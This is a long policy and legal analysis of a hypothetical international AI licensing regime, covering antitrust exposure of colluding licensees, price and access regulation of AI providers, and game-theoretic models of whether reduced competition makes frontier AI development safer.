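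The United States is more lenient with its own exporters. Under another part of the 1982 legislation, the Commerce Department can certify companies' joint export activities if the Justice Department agrees. A certificate gives limited immunity as long as the activities do not substantially reduce competition or unreasonably affect prices at home. About 80 certificates were active when the guidelines appeared. The two American licensees could therefore apply for permission to set prices together in Brazil, but a certificate would not protect them from Brazilian law. The EU and China also apply their competition laws to foreign conduct that affects their markets, according to TLB's *Throwback Thursday* post on *Hartford Fire*.

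### Official acts of foreign governments

All five licensees, including the private ones, could then invoke the act of state doctrine, under which an American court will not declare invalid a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. A machinists' union that sued OPEC and its thirteen member countries in 1978 over the price of oil lost because of this doctrine. In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC*, Judge Choy (1981) wrote that any relief would amount to ordering foreign states to change how they profited from their own resources. He thought the president and Congress were better placed to handle such a sensitive dispute, and he found no international consensus against cartels.

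Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, represented OPEC on appeal. As a Supreme Court justice, he later undermined OPEC's victory with his opinion in *W.S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990). In that case, a company that had lost a Nigerian government contract accused the winner of bribery. Scalia let the lawsuit go ahead even though it might embarrass Nigeria, because the court did not have to decide whether the contract was valid.

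The federal appeals courts disagree about what this means for cartels. In 2022 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed a suit over the price of phone calls and money transfers to Haiti. The customers alleged that companies and Haitian officials had fixed the prices through a presidential order and two central bank circulars, and had disguised the scheme as a tax for schools, according to Justia's *Celestin v. Caribbean Air Mail, Inc* (2022). The court reasoned that the order could be valid in Haiti while the agreement behind it was illegal in America. But TLB's *Second Circuit Rejects Act of State Doctrine in Antitrust Case* lists conflicting decisions from three other circuits. In one of them, from 2018, the Ninth Circuit threw out a claim about a Mexican state company that had agreed to sell its salt only through Mitsubishi.

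The hospital group should therefore sue in New York if it can. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the federal courts in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

Even in New York, the group would probably fail if it argued that the participating states had issued too few licences, because it would have to sue the states over an act of regulation, for which they are probably immune. The guidelines also give the grant of a licence as an example of an official act that American enforcers may choose not to challenge. So customers can sue over collusion among licensees, but probably not over the states' decision to limit the number of licences.

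### Orders to collude

The Canadian companies' best defence is foreign sovereign compulsion, the claim that their government forced them to act as they did. American courts accept this defence only within narrow limits. Under the guidelines, enforcers will drop a case if refusing the order would have brought severe penalties, if the companies could obey it entirely within the country that gave it, and if the government was acting as a government rather than a trader.

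One example in the guidelines closely resembles the hospital group's case. Three countries urge their producers to cut output together, but only one orders them to. Only the producers under orders have a defence, however strongly the other governments favoured the cuts. The French company and the two American ones would therefore stay in the case. The Canadian companies might escape, unless they had used subsidiaries in the United States to fix the price.

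The Canadian companies could also appeal to comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. In *Hartford Fire*, nineteen American states accused London reinsurers of conspiring to deny cover for certain environmental risks. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was legal in Britain. The Court found, by five votes to four, no real conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require what American law prohibited.

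A dispute over vitamin C tested what happens when foreign law seems to require price fixing. By 2001 Chinese producers supplied 60% of the world market, and in 2005 American buyers sued them for fixing prices. The producers largely admitted the conduct but said Chinese law had required it. China's commerce ministry supported them, in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The trial judge was unconvinced, and in 2013 a jury found two companies liable for $54.1 million, which was tripled and adjusted to give a judgment of about $148 million.

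The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in 2016 because it thought it had to accept any reasonable account a foreign government gave of its own law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2018 and told the lower court to consider such an account carefully, along with the government's motives and past statements. The Second Circuit did so in August 2021 and dismissed the case again, in an opinion that FindLaw published as *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*. The case ended on October 3, 2022, when the justices declined to hear it, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022).

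The judges disagreed about how much the Chinese rules had required. To export vitamin C, a company needed an official stamp on its contract, which it could get at any price above $3.35 a kilogram. The producers had at one point agreed on a minimum of $9.20, though within weeks they were all undercutting it. The majority held that the rules also required companies to coordinate their actual prices, and that this created a true conflict with American law. The dissenting judge replied that nobody had ordered the producers to charge more than $3.35. They could also have resigned from the industry committee that set the prices. In 2002, China had told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C.

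The dissent has the better argument on the facts. TLB also criticises the majority, arguing that a company that blames a foreign order should have to show that it faced severe penalties and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. But the ruling stands in New York, so the court there may be less favourable to the hospital group on comity, even though it would be more favourable on acts of state.

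Under the dissent's approach, the Canadian companies would be liable for the difference between the $8 their government ordered and the $10 they agreed on, a total of $4 million, or $12 million once damages are tripled. Under the majority's approach, they might owe nothing if their government had also ordered them, in general terms, to coordinate prices with their rivals. A government that wanted to protect its licensees would therefore do better to issue a vague order than a precise one.

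The majority considered it significant that the State Department had taken no position and the Justice Department had not prosecuted. In a suit over AI, the State Department might well side with the defendants if the United States itself had negotiated the licensing treaty.

### Shields for the American licensees

The two American companies have no foreign order to rely on, so they would look for protection in American law. The state-action doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price. The Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states. Private companies acting under a state programme get the same protection only if the state meets two conditions set out in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly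 stated its policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California failed the second condition in *Midcal* because it enforced the wine prices that producers chose but did not check whether those prices were reasonable.

In 2015 the Court ruled that official bodies run by people from the industry they regulate also need supervision. Practising dentists dominated North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but nobody independent had supervised its campaign. An AI licensing board made up of developers' employees would have the same weakness.

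The state-action doctrine would not protect the defendants here, because it covers only American states and companies that carry out those states' policies, not foreign governments or bodies created by treaty. Federal officials' knowledge of the agreement would not protect them either. In a 1940 case about gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" their programmes. The meetings under the White House Accord also give the companies no immunity, which is why some people have sought an explicit exemption for talks about AI safety.

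Congress can also displace antitrust law without saying so, by regulating an industry in a way that conflicts with it. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over newly issued shares. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit even though the financial regulator itself disapproved of the conduct. The Court reasoned that the conduct was central to what securities law regulates, that the regulator had authority over it and used that authority, and that the regulator's instructions to the banks might have clashed with an antitrust court's.

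If the American licensing law dealt only with safety, the two companies could not plausibly argue that it had displaced the ban on price fixing. But if it also let the regulator supervise supply agreements among licensees, they would have a much better case. Congress could rule out that argument with one sentence preserving the antitrust laws, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The drafters would then have to word any later exemption for safety agreements as an exception to that sentence.

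Lobbying has its own protection, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. Companies may jointly ask the government for rules that hurt their competitors, as long as the request is not a sham meant to harass those competitors. So Zuckerberg and the other signatories could safely propose terms for the Accord. Under the guidelines, American enforcers also tolerate lobbying of foreign governments. In one example, a mining company complains to a foreign ministry about the safety of a rival's technique, and the ministry temporarily closes the rival's mine. American enforcers would not act against the company that complained. An AI licensee that asked a regulator to block a competitor's open-weight model would be equally safe.

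This protection does not extend to carrying out the agreement the companies lobbied for. It is also weaker where a private body writes the rules. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The association's code strongly influenced state and local law, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that packing a private meeting was not lobbying the government. Licensees that packed a private AI standards committee would also risk losing the protection.

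### The European position

A hospital in Lyon that paid the same price would sue under EU law, where state ownership is even less of a defence. Article 106 of the EU's main treaty applies the competition rules to public companies and to those with special or exclusive rights. For such companies, it also forbids member states to maintain measures that break the rules. Companies entrusted with a service of general economic interest, such as delivering mail to remote villages, are exempt if competition law would obstruct their work. France would struggle to use this exception, even if its developer provides a public service to hospitals, because it would have to show that the service depended on fixing prices with four rivals.

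EU law also deals more firmly than American law with governments that order companies to collude. For decades, an Italian law required match manufacturers to belong to a consortium, the Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi (CIF), which divided production among them. After a German manufacturer complained that it could not get its matches into Italian shops, Italy's competition authority investigated. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the authority had to set aside any national law that required companies to break the EU's competition rules.

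Under the ruling, though, if the law left companies no room to compete, the authority cannot fine them for what they did before it set the law aside, and their customers cannot claim damages for that period. If the law only encouraged companies to collude, they can be fined, though perhaps less. So if France had ordered its developer into the agreement, the Lyon hospital might get lower prices in future but no compensation. The ruling concerned a member state's own law and did not decide what should happen if the order came from Canada.

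### A treaty that forbids orders to collude

A treaty can oblige a country to change a law that American and European courts have no power to repeal. In the late 1990s Mexico wrote a price agreement and a division of the market into law. It required its telephone companies to charge foreign carriers the same price for connecting international calls to Mexican customers. Telmex, the dominant company, negotiated the price for everyone, and the rules divided the incoming calls among the companies in proportion to the outgoing calls each handled.

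The United States complained to the WTO, where Mexico had promised to maintain measures that would prevent its major telephone companies from engaging in anti-competitive practices. Mexico argued that conduct required by law could not count as an anti-competitive practice. In April 2004 a WTO panel rejected this argument, finding that a state could not escape the promise by ordering the conduct it had promised to prevent. Mexico did not appeal, and agreed to drop the rules.

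The promise covered only telecoms, and only countries that had made it. Customers could not have enforced it, because only governments can bring WTO cases. The usual penalty is trade retaliation, which does not compensate the people who overpaid. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after which a losing government could block a ruling by appealing it. An AI licensing treaty could include a promise like Mexico's but would need a better way to enforce it.

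### Clauses for the licence

The treaty could require every state-owned developer and its government, as a condition of the developer's licence, to waive immunity in any case about selling AI services. American courts would enforce the waiver because it is one of the exceptions to immunity in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The waiver should also cover the seizure of commercial property, since a state that has lost its immunity from a lawsuit can still be immune from having some of its property seized to pay the judgment. Governments may refuse because a foreign court could then award triple damages against public money, or question officials who also run military projects. They could limit both risks by moving commercial sales into a separate company with its own assets and applying the waiver only to that company.

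Licensees could also consent in advance to a named court or arbitration tribunal. The hospital group would then know where to sue, and the result would not depend on whether it sued in New York or San Francisco. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, and no treaty on enforcing court judgments has as many members. But arbitration is usually private, so one customer might win without others learning that they had overpaid too. The tribunal would therefore have to publish its decisions and let competition authorities take part. The United States might object to losing jury trials and triple damages, which other governments would oppose. Many states will also want their own courts to decide cases about companies they regard as vital to national security.

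A ban on orders to collude could read:

> No participating state may require or encourage licensees to agree on prices, customers, territories or sales volumes. A licensee may rely on a state's order as a defence only for conduct that the order expressly required, and only if the state published the order and notified the other participating states before the licensee acted on it.

Under this clause the vitamin C producers would have had no defence for agreeing on prices above $3.35, and a ministry could not have reinterpreted its rules after the lawsuit began. States may still want the power to ration computing time in a war, or to order every developer to slow down after an accident. A customer could call either a limit on sales volumes, so the clause would need an exception for published emergency and safety orders, and governments would be tempted to apply that exception too broadly.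 The United States would also have to stop issuing its licensees certificates for joint exports, which Congress might see as giving up an advantage.

The duty to give records to competition authorities, proposed earlier to prevent a repeat of the Westinghouse litigation, should extend to the tribunal that hears customers' claims. American enforcers demand documents held abroad and do not accept a foreign secrecy law as a sufficient excuse, but a private customer has less influence over a foreign government. In the vitamin C case, the Chinese ministry opposed a request for confidential papers that one producer had exchanged with it. An AI developer's records could contain real military secrets, so states will resist this clause more than the others. A security-cleared examiner could read the records and tell the tribunal only what they show about prices and customers. If a state still refused,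 the tribunal could assume that the missing papers supported the customer. That would be unfair to a licensee that wanted to disclose them, so the state should pay the resulting damages itself.

If a developer's government rejected these terms, the licensing body could still license the developer to train frontier models but not to sell them in other participating states. The government would lose export revenue but could keep its military work secret. This threat would work best against countries that need foreign customers, and less well against the United States, which has a large domestic market and could refuse to join.

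## Setting price and access duties for a small group of providers

Competition law can punish licensees for agreeing on a price, but in the United States it does little about a high price that each sets alone. If entry stays closed, no newcomer will undercut that price. The regulator would then have to protect customers directly by controlling what licensees charge and whom they must serve, as regulators of telephone and electricity companies have done.

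The main proposal for imposing price and access duties on AI providers comes from legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications at the top, and argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers. Businesses in the upper layers depend on these companies and often compete with them too. For example, a developer that sells both a model and a legal research service built on it could charge other legal research firms more for the model or give them a slower version. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before this happens, because antitrust cases take years and an established industry has more power to block new rules.

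### Equal treatment and a duty to supply

One of Narechania and Sitaraman's rules would make a provider publish its prices and offer the same terms to every customer, including rivals that build on its models. American courts rarely impose such a duty. In one case they describe, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to sell them the lines at all. An AI licence would therefore have to create the duty.

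Requiring equal prices does not stop a licensee that owns one of its customers from undercutting the others. Suppose a legal research service uses 10 million tokens per subscriber each month and the licensee charges everyone $2 per million. Tokens cost $20 per subscriber and other expenses add $15, so an independent firm must charge at least $35 to cover its costs. The licensee sells its own service for $30. On paper that service loses $5 per subscriber, but the $20 it pays for tokens stays inside the company.

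The regulator should ask whether the licensee's service could cover its costs if the licensee had to pay the published token price itself. Here it could not, so the licensee would have to cut the token price to $1.50 or raise its subscription to $35. If it raised the subscription, the rule would protect the rival but customers would pay more.

### Separation and public alternatives

A stricter rule would forbid a company to work in two layers at once. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman think that separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a business, but to check equal treatment it must monitor many small decisions or rely on complaints from firms that are afraid to offend their supplier.

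They would mainly separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Separating models from applications would be harder because a chatbot is little more than a model with a text interface. It would also require OpenAI to sell ChatGPT. Separation can also remove a competitor. Goldstein and Salib point out, for example, that Google's own chips now compete with Nvidia's.

A government could instead offer a public alternative, such as the supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public service that only rents capacity from the dominant cloud companies would strengthen them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state developer would add much, since private money is already plentiful and the scarce resource is talent, for which Meta reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million. Their objection is weaker if entry is closed, because a licensed public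 developer would then add a seller when private investors could not. Even a public model some months behind the leaders would limit what licensees could charge for their older models. But the state would compete with companies it regulates, so the public developer and the regulator would need to be independent of each other.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, in which customers own the provider and receive its profits. Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier developers have no profits to share as long as they spend everything on research.

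### Objections to treating AI as a utility

Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to regulating price and quality, because a regulator would have to judge which improvements were worth paying for when even leading researchers disagree about what will work. They would rather let many companies make large, risky investments and keep some of the profits. By their figures, OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, and in August, without price controls, a better one cost $1.25.

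Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* warns that regulators who act before they can show harm may suppress useful arrangements, such as partnerships between start-ups and cloud companies.

McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, supports utility regulation only for services that meet five conditions. The service must have lasting economies of scale or network effects, differ little between sellers, be separable from competitive businesses, have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough, and serve an important social purpose. AI models would probably not meet these conditions, because they differ from one another and the leading model changes often, though basic computing power comes closer.

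These are good reasons not to regulate an open market, but they are weaker if a closed licence keeps out the followers that would otherwise compete away high profits. Goldstein and Salib's warning about forecasts still applies, so a regulator should begin with equal treatment, which requires no forecast, and control prices only where customers lack a good alternative.

### Rate-of-return regulation

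The older way to control prices is to let a company recover its costs plus a fair return on its investment. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, gives the formula

R = B × r + E + d + T,

where R is the revenue the company may collect in a year, B is the value of its assets after depreciation, r is the allowed rate of return, E is operating expenses, d is the year's depreciation and T is tax.

Consider an illustrative AI provider with fixed costs of $10 billion a year, variable costs of $1 per million tokens and sales of 10¹⁶ tokens. The fixed costs come to another $1 per million tokens, so the break-even price is $2. Suppose that the fixed costs consist of a 10% return on $20 billion of assets, $5 billion of depreciation, $2.5 billion of salaries and other expenses, and $0.5 billion of tax. Variable costs add $10 billion to E, and the formula gives

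R = $2 billion + $12.5 billion + $5 billion + $0.5 billion = $20 billion,

which is again $2 per million tokens.

This method reassures investors, because the regulator can't arbitrarily cut prices below cost. But the company has little reason to save money, since customers pay whatever it spends. It may also invest too much, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect. If investors would accept an 8% return and the regulator allows 10%, each extra $1 billion of chips earns shareholders $20 million a year more than they require, even if the chips do nothing useful.

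Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that raising energy utilities' allowed return on shareholders' money by one percentage point led to about 5% more new investment. They estimated that consumers may be overpaying by $2 billion to $20 billion a year because regulators had not lowered allowed returns in line with financial markets.

Some regulators allow a return only on assets that are "used and useful", but an AI developer can always find an experiment to run on spare chips. Rate-of-return regulation could thus reward licensees for buying the computing power they need to race faster.

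Chips are also hard to value. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, chips that cost $20 billion two years ago could be matched for about $9 billion today. If the regulator bases prices on the original cost, customers pay for outdated equipment, but if it uses the replacement cost, investors may not get their money back. A licensee could also shift part of the cost of an unregulated business, such as its military work, onto its regulated customers.

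### Price caps

A price cap gives a company more reason to save, because it keeps whatever it saves until the next review. Britain adopted this approach when it privatised British Telecom (BT) in 1984. The formula, known as RPI − X after the retail price index, is

new cap = old cap × (1 + inflation − X).

X is how much the company should be able to cut its prices in real terms. If inflation is 5% and X is 3%, the company may raise its prices by 2%.

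The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed the formula after rejecting both a limit on BT's rate of return and a levy on its profits. Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that the Treasury wanted an X of 3% to 5%, or even 7.5%, while BT wanted 1% at most. They agreed on 3% after about 15 months, and only by extending the cap to long-distance calls. Littlechild and a colleague had described the cap as a temporary measure, "inappropriate if competition is not expected to emerge". He later recommended it for water companies anyway, but the original warning applies to a closed AI licence.

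A wrong forecast of X, the rate at which the price cap falls each year relative to inflation, can be very costly. Suppose, ignoring inflation, that a provider's unit cost halves in a year, from $2 to $1, while its cap falls by only 10%, from $2 to $1.80. If it charges the full $1.80 and still sells 10 billion units, it earns $8 billion, a margin of 44%. If both trends continue, the margin widens each year.

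| Year | Cap per million tokens | Unit cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 0% |
| 1 | $1.80 | $1.00 | 44% |
| 2 | $1.62 | $0.50 | 69% |
| 3 | $1.46 | $0.25 | 83% |

Setting the cap too low is also dangerous. If the regulator had expected costs to fall by 80%, it would have set the cap at $0.40, and the provider would have lost $6 billion. A licensee facing such losses might cut spending on safety testing. Sales forecasts also matter, because doubling sales would lower the unit cost from $2 to $1.50 even without technical progress.

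British electricity distributors earned such high profits under their first price caps that newspapers demanded intervention. Littlechild, then the regulator, proposed large price cuts in 1994. He reopened the review and tightened the caps again after a takeover bid for one distributor, Northern Electric, and heavy media criticism, as he described in a lecture (Littlechild, 2024). Public anger at utility profits also led to a special tax on the privatised companies in 1997, according to the economics consultancy Oxera (2018). Companies have less reason to make large savings if they expect a regulator to take them back.

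In practice, price caps came to resemble the rate-of-return regulation they replaced. When BT earned more than its cost of capital in 1988, its regulator set a cap that would eliminate the excess within four years, according to the World Bank.

### How fast AI prices fall

The evidence suggests that no single X would suit AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token to track how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year, or 80% to 90%. On a set of difficult science questions, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold, across tests and levels of performance.

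By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

Past prices also reflect competition that a closed licence would weaken. Gundlach and colleagues attributed only about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms. They attributed some of the rest to cheaper hardware and suspected that competition had pushed down the prices of closed models. A regulator that assumed prices would keep falling at the full past rate might therefore set X too high.

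*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that one index of token prices had dropped below $1 per million tokens in October 2026, down 54% since late May. Customers had switched to cheaper open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices. But in November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the rental price of AI chips had risen over the year. A price cap based only on token prices could therefore have caused a provider that rents its chips to lose money.

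### A cap that adjusts

The regulator could rely less on its forecasts by having the provider share profits and losses with customers. If the illustrative provider earned $8 billion under a cap of $1.80 and returned half, customers would get back $0.40 per million tokens and in effect pay $1.40. Burns and Weyman-Jones (2010) cite research in which prices tied partly to actual costs generally served consumers much better than pure caps when costs were uncertain. However, the provider would keep only half of each dollar it saved, and the regulator would again have to audit its accounts.

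If the regime permits open models, the regulator could instead base the cap on what independent companies charge to run an open model of similar ability. Gundlach and colleagues expect these prices to stay fairly close to the cost of computing, because anyone can offer the service. This method works only for abilities that open models have reached.

The cap could also exempt models less than six months old. Developers have usually led open models by about that long, so they would keep a similar reward for improving their own. But the exemption would encourage them to release new models more often. To limit this, the regulator could grant a new exemption only to a model that had passed a full safety review and was clearly more capable than the last.

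### Equal quality when models change

A unit of electricity is the same from one year to the next, but an AI provider may change its model every month. It can raise a customer's bill this way without raising the price per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens at $2 per million costs 0.2 cents. If a new version uses 5,000 tokens at $1.80 per million, the cost rises to 0.9 cents.

A cap should therefore apply to the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Independent evaluators would have to keep the tasks secret, as with safety tests, and replace them regularly. No set would represent every customer, since a hospital and a game studio need different things. The licensee would have to keep a capped model available for, say, two years, unless it offered one that did at least as well for the same total cost.

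The regulator can require equal treatment without measuring quality. It could give outside customers the right to the same model version, speed and usage limits as the licensee's own applications, from the same day. The licensee would need an exception for internal safety testing. That exception would need a time limit, perhaps 30 days, because the licensee could otherwise use it to give its own products a head start.

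### Rationing computing power

A duty to supply everyone has little effect when the provider has run out of capacity. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, an outside tool for running AI agents. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who said the subscriptions had not been built for such heavy use. The company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API", the service through which other software uses its models. OpenClaw's users could still pay by the token. The restriction may have been a sensible response to a shortage, but a regulator would want to know whether Anthropic's own agent tools faced similar limits.

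In a shortage, a licensee could cut supply to every customer, including its own applications, by the same percentage. If customers wanted 12 units of computing and the licensee had 10, each would get about 83% of what it wanted. Customers would learn to exaggerate their needs, so the rule should use their average consumption over the previous three months. New customers have no record, so the licensee could reserve 5% of capacity for them. Hospitals and emergency services should be served first.

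The regulator would also have to decide whether licensees must cut their own training during a shortage. A licensee could create a shortage by moving chips from customers to its next model, which would also speed up the race. The regulator could require licensees to cut training by the same percentage as customer access, with an exception for safety research. Developers would be tempted to describe much of their training as safety research, so the regulator should approve exempt projects in advance.

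### Customers in other countries

National utility regulators mostly deal with local customers, but an AI licensee can serve customers worldwide from a few data centres. The treaty could give customers in every participating state the same right to service and let prices differ only to reflect local taxes and costs. In a shortage, the licensee would then have to cut supply at home and abroad by the same percentage.

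A single world price could hurt poorer countries, because a licensee would probably set it with American customers in mind. The rules could allow lower prices in those countries as long as every customer there could get them. Companies might then buy discounted tokens there and resell them elsewhere. A ban on resale would prevent that, but it would also help licensees divide markets, so the regulator should limit any ban to discounted tokens.

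Governments will sometimes cut off foreign customers, as the United States briefly did with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The treaty could require 90 days' notice of a cutoff, except in an emergency, so that a foreign hospital, for example, has time to change providers. Customers outside the participating states would have only their contracts to protect them, though licensees could be required to give them the same notice.

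### Refusing dangerous customers

An AI provider has more reason than an electricity company to ask what customers will do with its service, because it should refuse to help someone build a weapon. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that making providers liable for misuse could push them to screen customers. A provider that faces heavy liability for misuse but no penalty for refusing legitimate customers will refuse too many of them. It could also use safety as a pretext to shut out a competitor.

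The licence should let the licensee refuse access only on grounds that the safety regulator has approved and published, such as credible evidence of planned violence or a failure to prove identity for access to advanced biology tools. The licensee should apply the same grounds to its own applications. It should restrict access as little as possible. If a drug company can't show that its laboratory is secure, for instance, the licensee could withhold help with dangerous viruses but still let the company use the model for its accounts.

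To catch refusals made on a pretext, the regulator could compare how often a licensee refuses competitors with how often it refuses other customers. It could also apply for access through test accounts, since a business that depends on a licensee may be afraid to complain. Publishing the grounds for refusal will help some dangerous customers disguise themselves, so the methods for detecting them should stay secret.

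### An appeal procedure

A customer that has been refused access needs a quick decision, especially if it has built its business on one model. The following procedure would take about five weeks.

| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The licensee states the ground for refusal and what the customer could do to remove it. It sends any secret evidence to the regulator. | 2 working days |
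| Internal review | A senior employee outside the sales and product teams reconsiders the decision. | 5 working days |
| Independent panel | A safety expert, a competition expert and a lawyer, all with security clearance, hear both sides. The licensee must show that the risk is real and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. | 15 working days |
| Order | The panel upholds the refusal, narrows it or orders the licensee to supply the customer. It publishes its reasons without the dangerous details. | 3 working days |
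| Court | Either side may appeal on a point of law. The panel's order applies in the meantime unless the court suspends it. | Set by the court |

An existing customer should keep access during the appeal for uses that are not in dispute. The licensee could suspend the disputed use at once if it had evidence of serious danger, but otherwise would have to give 30 days' notice. If the panel found that safety was a pretext, the licensee would compensate the customer and could face a fine. A licensee that had acted in good faith on reasonable evidence would owe nothing, because the threat of damages might otherwise lead it to serve customers it believed were dangerous.

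The customer would not see the secret evidence, so a security-cleared advocate should challenge it on the customer's behalf. A malicious customer could still learn something about a provider's defences by appealing repeatedly, so the panel should be able to reject further appeals that contain no new evidence.

The panel could not hear every case. If a licensee had 100 million accounts, suspended one in a thousand each year, and a tenth of those users appealed, the panel would receive 10,000 cases a year. It should prioritize businesses that build on the models and people whom every licensee has refused. Other individuals would get the internal review, and the regulator would check a random sample of those decisions. Some people would lose access unfairly and never get an independent hearing.

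## Judging whether collusion would make AI development safer

Rules on price and access are based on the assumption that collusion among licensees only does harm. Some supporters of licensing might argue instead that developers can be more careful when they stop competing, and that it is worth paying more for tokens to avoid a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends mostly on what the licensees agree on.

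### Five possible agreements

Licensees could agree on prices, sales volumes, the pace of capability gains, safety spending, or the publication of safety results. Agreeing on one of these doesn't mean agreeing on the others. Licensees that fixed token prices might compete harder on capability, as the regulated airlines did on the number of flights, and so speed up the race.

An agreement to limit sales could speed up AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that start with 45% of their computing power serving customers, 50% in capability research and 5% in safety research. If they agreed to cut sales by a third, they could move 15% of their computing power into capability research. A limit on research would free chips for customers, so current models might get cheaper while better ones arrived later. If licensees limited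 research but left the freed chips idle, they would be restricting output as well as slowing development.

If developers spend more on safety, they may also race faster, which would offset some of the benefit. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a judgement taken from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. When every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to 54%, because the share spent on research also rises, from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for serving customers. The model probably exaggerates this response, because it assumes developers earn nothing from serving customers during the race.

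Publishing safety results lets every developer copy a good safeguard, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of being first. Publishing capability research would. Gan shows that if all developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign developers that haven't joined any agreement.

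### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of the danger. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

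A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

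*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which is the same as *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

Let *n* be the number of teams, *e* the enmity between them, and *µ* how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a larger *µ*.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

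| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. Fewer teams are safer in every case shown in the table, but not in all cases. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams reduce safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

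Licensees could lower their enmity by sharing profits or merging projects. Fixing prices would not be enough, because the team that lost the race would still lose its customers. The model also has a single finish line, and no team can respond to seeing a rival slow down.

### When firms race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago study by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. The first to succeed wins an enormous prize, but a catastrophe would hurt every firm. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the danger rises even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

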